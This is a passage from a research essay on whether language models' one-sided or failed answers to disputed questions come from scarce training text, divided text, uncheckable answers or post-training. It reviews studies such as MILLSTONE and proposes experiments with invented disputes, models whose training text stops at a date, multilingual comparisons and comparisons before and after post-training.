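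The lack of a common scale may not stop a model from learning how people weigh values, either. Queloz accepts that people can have good reasons for putting one value first in a given situation. If those reasons follow patterns, a model could learn the patterns without a formula. Lee and Goldwasser's predictions of individual verdicts suggest that such patterns exist but are weak, at least in the form GPT-4o could use.

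Some moral inferences also work well. If it is wrong to break a promise to save an hour, it is wrong to break the same promise to save a minute. Queloz claims only that truths about values are at least partly unsystematic, and he does not say how much. He also considers the objection that science is a patchwork of separate models, as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues. He replies that scientific models still describe a single material world and fit together well within each field, whereas no such shared world underlies values.

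The argument is about what models could do in principle, and Queloz thinks current ones make only limited use of the connections between truths. Krestnikov's experiments support this. Arithmetic is highly systematic, but his models still learned coherent false rules about as readily as true ones. The difference in how today's models perform in mathematics and in ethics is therefore probably due more to checked answers in post-training than to the connections between mathematical truths.

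### The same issues, different models

Post-training can also cause one-sidedness directly, whether or not an answer can be checked. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) had models choose a side on issues from a website that presents both sides of American controversies. It covered 107 issues, with six neutral wordings for each, and asked each wording 15 times. Five models answered questions on every issue, and four more answered questions on ten issues on which the first five had disagreed.

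The five models' support for a position differed by less than 10 percentage points on 26 issues and by more than 80 points on 12. The table shows some of these issues.

| Issue | Most support | Least support |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the US penny | Llama 3.1 8B, 100% | Claude Opus 4, 1.1% |
| Sanctuary cities, which limit help to immigration authorities | Llama 3.1 405B, 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.2% |
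| Gun control | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 98.9% | Claude Opus 4, 14.4% |
| School uniforms | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100% | Claude Opus 4, 16.7% |
| Reparations for slavery | Llama 3.1 405B, 100% | Claude Opus 4, 17.8% |

Some of these gaps arise because models decline to choose, not because they hold different opinions. Claude Opus 4 declined to choose in 83.3% of its 90 answers about gun control. Of the about 15 answers that took a side, 13 supported gun control, so it mostly agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku when it did choose. On reparations, it declined 74.4% of the time and supported them in about 70% of the remaining answers.

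The wording of the questions also matters. On six of the 12 issues, exactly 83.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers supported the position. This would happen if the model always supported the position under five of the six wordings and always opposed it under the sixth. All five models favoured the "pro" side on most issues, which may partly reflect a tendency to agree.

School uniforms are a clearer case. Triedman and Shmatikov describe Claude Opus 4 as strongly against them, while Claude 3.5 Haiku supported them every time. Both models come from Anthropic and may have learned from similar text, though outsiders can't confirm this. If they did, they had about the same amount of text on school uniforms, with about the same split between the two sides, so neither scarcity nor disagreement could by itself explain why they gave opposite answers. Some other difference, such as their size or post-training,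 would have to be involved.

Divided text could still explain why a small difference has such a large effect. Suppose one model gives a position a probability of 52% and another gives it 48%. If both always state their more probable answer, the first always supports the position and the second never does. A slight change in post-training could therefore reverse a model's answer on an evenly divided question, but would have no visible effect where the text favours one side by nine to one.

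The models' positions also seem weakly held. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding a single argument in favour reduced its rate of opposition to 6.7%.

Claude Opus 4's refusals are the most direct sign of post-training. It declined more than 30% of the time on 19 issues, while the other models declined about 0.2% of the time on average. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained it to avoid giving political views, but they have no direct evidence. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even equal numbers from each side. Balanced arguments don't settle a dispute, and Claude Opus 4 had probably read similar ones in training, so neither missing knowledge nor disagreement in the training text explains the change well.

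Whether such a refusal is a failure depends on what the user wanted. The prompts required the models to pick a side, and a model that won't take a position on gun control may still be able to explain the arguments for and against it. In Queloz's view, the person who has to act on the final judgement about which value matters more should be the one to make it, so a model could reasonably leave that step to the user.

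Comparing a model before and after post-training gives better evidence than comparing finished models from different developers. Triedman and Shmatikov cite Rozado (2024), who found that pretrained models were relatively unbiased on political questions but leaned left after further training. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who found that pretraining on politically biased text shifted what models produced. So both pretraining and later training can affect which side a model takes. These studies relied partly on political questionnaires, and Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed that models' answers to such questions can change when researchers reword the prompt or stop forcing a choice.

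## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

To separate the explanations, researchers have to vary three things one at a time: the amount of text, how that text divides among competing answers, and the post-training. At least six proposed experiments could do this with existing methods, and researchers have already run parts of several.

### Changing the amount of text and the split separately

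The main proposal is to pretrain a model on ordinary text mixed with documents about invented disputes. For example, some documents might date the opening of an invented bridge to 1871 and others to 1894. The researchers choose how many documents give each date and invent many such bridges so that chance differences average out.

Each bridge in the first group gets 1,000 documents, 900 dating it to 1871 and 100 to 1894. Each bridge in the second group gets 200 documents, 100 for each date. The 1894 date appears in 100 documents per bridge in both groups, but those are 10% of the bridge's documents in the first group and 50% in the second. If scarcity causes models' failures, models should recall 1894 equally well in both groups. If disagreement is the cause, they should recall it better in the second group, where fewer documents contradict it.

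Two smaller groups make the test stronger. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Documents per bridge | Giving 1871 | Giving 1894 | Recall of 1894 under scarcity | Recall of 1894 under disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, split 50/50 | 10 | 10 | Low | High |
| 100, split 90/10 | 90 | 10 | Low | Low |
| 200, split 50/50 | 100 | 100 | High | High |
| 1,000, split 90/10 | 900 | 100 | High | Low |

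The two explanations predict opposite results for the 20 evenly split documents and the 1,000 unevenly split ones, so comparing those groups would show which cause matters more. If both matter, recall should be lowest with 100 documents split 90/10 and highest with 200 split evenly.

These predictions are about recall rather than certainty. A model that copies its training text should recall 1894 better after the even split but also contradict itself more often, so researchers who scored only the stability of its answers could reach the wrong conclusion.

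Asking only when the bridge opened could miss some of what the model has learned. After training on the 90/10 split, a model that had learned both dates perfectly, and gave each as often as it appeared in the text, would still answer 1894 only 10% of the time. The researchers should also ask for every date the model knows, and use a cue that belongs to one account. If all the 1894 documents mention that floods delayed the work, they could ask when the bridge opened according to historians who mention the floods.

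If the model answers this cued question equally well in both groups but lists 1894 less often after the 90/10 split, it has learned both accounts, and the opposing text affects only which one it gives. If its cued answers are also worse after the split, the opposing text has interfered with learning.

The main confound is that the 90/10 group has 800 more documents about each bridge. Those documents might help the model by making the bridge familiar, or use up capacity it needs for other facts. A control group could have 100 documents for each date and another 800 that describe the bridge without dating it. It would match the 90/10 group in total documents and in documents for 1894, and differ only in the number for 1871. A second control, with 100 documents for 1894 and none for 1871, would show how well a model learns the date when nothing contradicts it.

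### What the central experiment would take

The scarcity explanation predicts no difference between the two groups with 100 documents for 1894, and a small study could easily miss a real difference. If recall is near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points with 100 bridges per group and about 4.4 points with 1,000. The researchers would also need to train several models, moving bridges between groups each time, because results vary between training runs. Krestnikov trained four models for each of his main comparisons.

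With 1,000 bridges in each of the six groups, the experiment needs 2.42 million documents, or 242 million tokens at 100 tokens each. That is less than 0.5% of the 54-billion-token corpus that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used to train a 7.24-billion-parameter model in *A Language Model from 1913*. Pretraining is the expensive part. Very small models would be cheaper but could give misleading results, since Gu and colleagues found that such models may learn almost nothing about invented people until those people make up a large share of the training text.

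Researchers already know how to write the documents. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used a language model to turn short Wikipedia passages into descriptions of invented people, countries and events. The model was told to write more than 20 sentences, each starting and ending with a name, and to use as few pronouns as possible. Such sentences make sense on their own, which is convenient for testing, but few people write like that. Some documents about a dispute should also mention the rival account and argue against it, as real authors do.

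Pham and colleagues have run the closest existing experiment. They included people with contradictory biographies and 1,000 people whose biographies didn't conflict. They also replaced the names of universities and companies with random words, which stops a model from favouring a famous one. But every conflict was between one biography and one other, so neither the amount of text nor the balance between the two sides varied. For the comparison model, they removed one biography from each pair, which took away text along with the conflict. All the models had also already finished pretraining.

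### Coherent minorities and reliable sources

The same set-up could show whether a minority account does better when it is part of a larger system. In a coherent version, the minority date for every bridge would be 23 years after the majority date, while in a scattered version the gap would vary randomly between bridges. Both versions would still have 900 documents for each bridge's majority date and 100 for its minority date.

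Krestnikov's results suggest that models would retain the coherent dates better. That result alone wouldn't favour either explanation. A consistent minority might compete more strongly, as the disagreement explanation implies, but documents about other bridges also provide evidence of the 23-year rule, so the model in effect has more text to learn from. Researchers could check for this by including bridges for which no document gives a minority date. If the model gives a date 23 years later when shown the minority's cue, it has learned the rule, and counting the documents about each bridge understates its exposure.

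Another version would give the model evidence that some sources are reliable. The documents would come from invented newspapers, and later documents would confirm one newspaper's reports about other bridges. That newspaper would then report the minority date. In a comparison group, the newspapers on both sides would have equally good records. The simplest forms of the scarcity and disagreement explanations both predict the same answers in the two groups, because each date appears equally often in both. If the model gives the minority date more often when the reliable newspaper reports it, then a model trained on divided text doesn't have to reproduce the split in its answers.

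Li and colleagues found an effect of this kind when each side had one document. Nobody knows whether it would persist if one side had nine times as many documents as the other. A newspaper that other documents confirm also agrees with the majority, which confounds reliability with popularity. To separate the two, some documents would have to show the newspaper being right when most others were wrong, for example by printing the others' corrections.

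### Matching contested questions with settled ones

Experiments with invented bridges can't show how much each cause contributes to models' difficulty with real disputes. Researchers could estimate that by taking a model with a published training corpus and comparing its performance on contested and settled questions that appear equally often in the corpus.

Researchers should compare contested questions with settled questions that also have two answers, since giving two answers is harder than giving one. Suppose 200 documents say that a bank opened in 1974 and 200 say 1976. Researchers could match this with a company that had two founders, each named in 200 documents. Only the bank's answers conflict. If scarcity is the cause, the model should give both answers about as often for the bank as for the company. If disagreement is the cause, it should leave one out more often for the bank.

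The main confound is that a page about one founder often names the other, so a model can learn both from a single page. A page that gives one opening year rarely mentions the rival year. Researchers would therefore have to match the number of documents that contain both answers as well. They would also have to label whether each document presents an answer as right or wrong. A language model could do this if people checked a sample of its labels.

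If the experiment uses a finished chatbot, worse answers on the contested half could have two causes besides human disagreement. Contested questions are often hard to check, and developers may train models to treat them differently. Testing the model before post-training would remove both causes.

Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 are suitable models because their developers publish their training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* includes results for both but counts documents in a different collection, so researchers could repeat its regression with the models' own data. However, these models are fairly weak. The 32-billion-parameter version gave both accounts on 15.0% of the questions. The 7-billion-parameter version did so on 5.2% and failed completely on 57%. A matched study would need better-covered facts, or most of its data would be failures.

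Two other findings from the same study would make this easier. Whether a question named or described its subject changed complete recall by only 0.65 percentage points on average across eight leading models (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 2.31), so researchers needn't match that part of the wording closely. Qwen3.6-27B also failed more often on questions whose correct answers had a lower probability, so researchers could use those probabilities to screen thousands of questions before paying for graded answers.

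### Adding text to a dispute

Matching does not show whether more text would help a model with a particular dispute. Researchers could test this by continuing to train identical copies of one pretrained model, each on different documents about the same question. The table shows the predictions for three kinds of added documents.

| 1,000 documents added | Under scarcity | Under disagreement |
|---|---|---|
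| All for one side | The model explains that side better | The model moves towards that side |
| For both sides, in the existing ratio | The model explains both sides better | The answers hardly change |
| Reporting that new evidence settles the question | The model gains about as much as from other relevant text | The model gives the settled answer consistently |

A further copy should get 1,000 unrelated documents, to show what extra training does by itself.

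Adding one-sided text to the training data is the least useful way to separate the explanations, because it raises both the number of documents that support a position and that position's share of the total. Yet researchers have studied this kind of addition most directly. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, cites evidence that further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media can shift a model's answers. That evidence shows that training text matters, which is true under both explanations.

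The wording of text that settles the dispute matters. Davidson and colleagues trained models that accepted both answers after an update, but the training data never included a sentence rejecting the old answer. One copy of the model should therefore get documents that only state the settled answer, and another should get documents that also explain why the rival is wrong. If only the second copy stops accepting the rival, the model lacked text about the dispute rather than more text supporting the settled answer.

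Nobody can honestly write documents that settle the interpretation of quantum mechanics, so researchers would have to use an invented dispute or one that ended after the model's original training. A model may also favour whatever it was trained on last. To check whether the change lasts, researchers would have to train all the copies on the same unrelated text afterwards and test them again. The experiment otherwise needs only an open model and a few thousand documents.

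### Models whose training text stops at a date

Some disputes have already ended, so researchers can compare models trained on text from before and after they ended. Anthropologists disagreed about whether modern humans interbred with Neanderthals until a Neanderthal genome, published in 2010, showed that they had. If too little training data causes models' failures, models with later cutoff dates should improve gradually as text on the subject builds up, including in the years before 2010. If disagreement causes the failures, models should improve little until anthropologists start to agree in print.

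A model's answers may change only gradually after 2010. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 documents from before the discovery, split evenly for and against interbreeding, and 200 from the next two years that all support it. The share supporting interbreeding then rises from 50% to 58% (700 of 1,200). A model that copied these shares would favor interbreeding only slightly more than before. If its support rose much further, it would probably have learned from the new documents why the old dispute was over.

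The main confound is that a discovery usually brings a burst of new text as well as agreement. Researchers could control for this by including disputes that attracted more and more text but were never settled. If models improve on those too, the additional text is helping.

Several groups have built suitable models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists yearly versions of ChronoGPT from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. It also lists 12 small TiMaGPT models, with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. These models would cover the Neanderthal question but not continental drift, which geologists largely settled in the 1960s. Comparing *GPT-1905* with the earlier GPT-1900 would be close to a matched test over a short period, since both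 have 3.29 billion parameters but GPT-1905's text runs five years later.

Later text can slip into these models' training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered out documents that looked too modern, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. In a study of resolved disputes, a model that had seen the outcome through such a leak would appear to have good judgement.

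Luo and colleagues trained their model, TypewriterLM, on text that stops at 1913, after removing library stamps, catalogue notes and web addresses. They then tested it on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. TypewriterLM and similar models predicted the descriptions less well for events after their cutoffs, while the performance of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, changed comparatively little with the date of the event. The same test could screen other models for leaks of later text, but researchers would still need to search the training corpus for the particular dispute.

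Poor scans are a less obvious problem. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Older models may therefore have too little readable text even where plenty was written.

They also built a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web text. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models' training texts differ in subject matter and quality as well as date, so it is better to compare models with neighbouring cutoff dates than an old model with a new one.

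Researchers also have to choose a suitable measure. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to long answers. A model can assign a wrong answer a higher probability than an authentic one because the wrong answer is phrased in modern language. Short answers such as "yes" and "no" reduce this problem.

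Date-limited models could also test whether a model can do better than copy its training text. Researchers would collect disputes that were evenly divided at the model's cutoff but have since been settled, and ask the model which side was right. With 50 disputes, random guessing would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time. A score that high, if no text from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data, would support the hope that true claims fit together in ways a model can detect. Levine and colleagues raise a similar question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Judging an existing dispute is easier, because the right answer is already in the training text.

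### One dispute in several languages

Languages provide another natural comparison, because they differ in how much text they have about a dispute and how evenly that text divides between the sides. Ideally, researchers would find a language with plentiful, balanced text and others where the text is scarce, one-sided or both. If scarcity causes poor answers, answers should be worst in the languages with little text. If disagreement causes them, answers should follow the balance of opinion in each language.

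Territorial disputes are convenient to test because the claimants often speak different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the claimants' languages and in English. The model must choose a claimant for each question, which reveals how its answers differ between languages, but it can't answer that the territory is in dispute.

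*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. Without documents, GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" in Vietnamese, English, Malay and Tagalog, and "PRC" (China) in both forms of written Chinese. If the answers simply followed the text in each language, one would expect Malaysia in Malay and the Philippines in Tagalog. The model may have relied on English text for languages with less training data. When it received English documents, its Chinese answers also changed to "Vietnam", although most of the documents were neutral.

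The main confound is that changing the language also changes the corpus. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) notes that its comparison can't separate the effect of the words themselves from the effect of the texts associated with them. In its results, Llama 4 gave more coercive strategic advice in Turkish than in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more cooperative advice in Turkish. If the Turkish training text were the only cause, we would expect two models trained on broadly similar Turkish text to shift in the same direction.

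Post-training could produce such differences. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a bias of 40 percentage points in answers about Taiwan's sovereignty from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which answered worse in English than in Chinese. If training text alone were responsible, we would expect worse answers in Chinese, since much of the Chinese text comes from mainland sources. The study suggests that developers may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative.

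Better controls would help separate the explanations. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on plain factual questions in each language before turning to East Asian disputes. If a model does equally badly on both in some language, it probably has learned too little of that language or its texts. If it does worse on the disputes than on the factual questions, that suggests another cause.

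*Same question, different history* (2026) used 21 disputes about who invented or discovered something. The study fixed its selection rule before collecting data and kept disputes between countries that share a language, because language and nationality aren't the same. It included magnetic resonance imaging as a control. Several people have a claim to it, but their countries don't dispute the credit. If national disputes cause answers to change with the language, answers about this invention shouldn't change. The study also estimated how much text was available, which a test of scarcity would need for every language and every side.

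Researchers could also keep the language the same and change the documents in the prompt. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), models answered questions about territories after retrieving articles from state media. Their answers differed most between languages when the articles retrieved for each question were aimed at foreign readers and came from the country associated with the question's language. This shows the effect of one-sided sources only when a model reads them while answering. To test their effect on learning, researchers could add invented disputes to pretraining text in two languages, choosing how much of this text each language has and how balanced it is. A second run with the languages swapped would separate the effect of the text from that of the language.

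### Before and after post-training

One experiment is to compare a pretrained model with the chatbot built from it, which keeps the pretraining corpus the same. If the pretrained model gives both accounts a fair share of probability and the chatbot always gives the same one, post-training is the likely cause. If the pretrained model already leaves out an account, the cause is its training text or how it learned from that text. This comparison can't separate scarcity from disagreement, because either would already affect the pretrained model.

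The main confound is that pretrained models continue text and may not answer questions at all. *Chronologic* reports that after post-training, talkie's score rose only from 20.3 to 22.6 on knowledge questions, but from 12.6 to 32.9 on constrained writing tasks. Most of the improvement may have come from doing the task properly rather than from knowing more. To make the comparison fairer, researchers could give both versions the same worked examples and compare the probabilities they assign to the same short answers.

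Post-training can also introduce new opinions. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers during post-training, which raised talkie's average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They acknowledge that this gave the model some modern habits, and a smaller version ended up answering in lists. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on answers that contain only words from a historical passage and a short list of grammatical words. A similar method could teach a model to answer questions about a dispute while adding as little as possible to what it learned in pretraining.

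A stronger experiment would apply several kinds of post-training to copies of one pretrained model. One kind would reward confident answers, and another would reward answers that describe both sides. If the researchers had planted the disputes in the training text, they would know how the text splits between the two sides and could measure how far each model's answers depart from that split.

The same approach could test the checkability explanation, which the other experiments mostly don't address. Researchers could start with a model like Krestnikov's, trained on mathematics in which half the solutions follow a coherent false rule. During post-training, a program would reward only correct solutions to equations, while graders would approve correct and false solutions to differentiation problems equally often. The two kinds of problem would have the same amount of training text and the same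 split between correct and false solutions.

If the lack of a reliable check is the cause, the model should abandon the false rule on new equations but keep using it in differentiation. If rewards for equations also improve differentiation, checking in one field can help in another, as Carl Shulman assumes in his plan for training AIs in philosophy. Equations may be easier than differentiation, so the researchers should swap the two in a second run. The experiment looks feasible because a program can already mark both kinds of problem. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model solved about a third of new problems after training on coherent errors, which leaves enough correct attempts to reward.

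### Which pairs each experiment leaves together

The final table lists the results to expect if each explanation were the only cause. No single experiment separates all four explanations, but two together would separate every pair. The experiment with invented disputes separates every pair except checkability and post-training. The comparison before and after post-training, with the added test of checked answers, separates every pair except scarcity and disagreement.

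| Experiment | Scarcity | Disagreement | Checkability | Post-training | Pairs it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented disputes, tested before post-training | More documents help | A larger share helps | No difference between groups | No difference between groups | Checkability and post-training |
| Matched questions, tested on a chatbot | Contested and settled questions come out equal | Contested questions do worse | Contested questions do worse if nobody can check them | Contested questions do worse if developers treat them differently | Any two of disagreement, checkability and post-training |
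| Text added to a dispute, with the same post-training | Balanced text helps | Only text that settles the dispute helps | No gain without checked answers | No gain | Checkability and post-training |
| Different cutoff dates, tested before post-training | Steady gain as text builds up | Gain once the text agrees | No change | No change | Checkability and post-training; also scarcity and disagreement if text grows as the dispute ends |
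| One dispute in several languages, tested on a chatbot | Worst where text is scarce | Answers follow each language's balance | Equally poor in every language | Any pattern, depending on the tuning | Post-training and any of the others |
| Before and after post-training, with checked answers for some problems | The pretrained model already fails | The pretrained model already fails | Only checked problems improve | The failure appears after post-training | Scarcity and disagreement |
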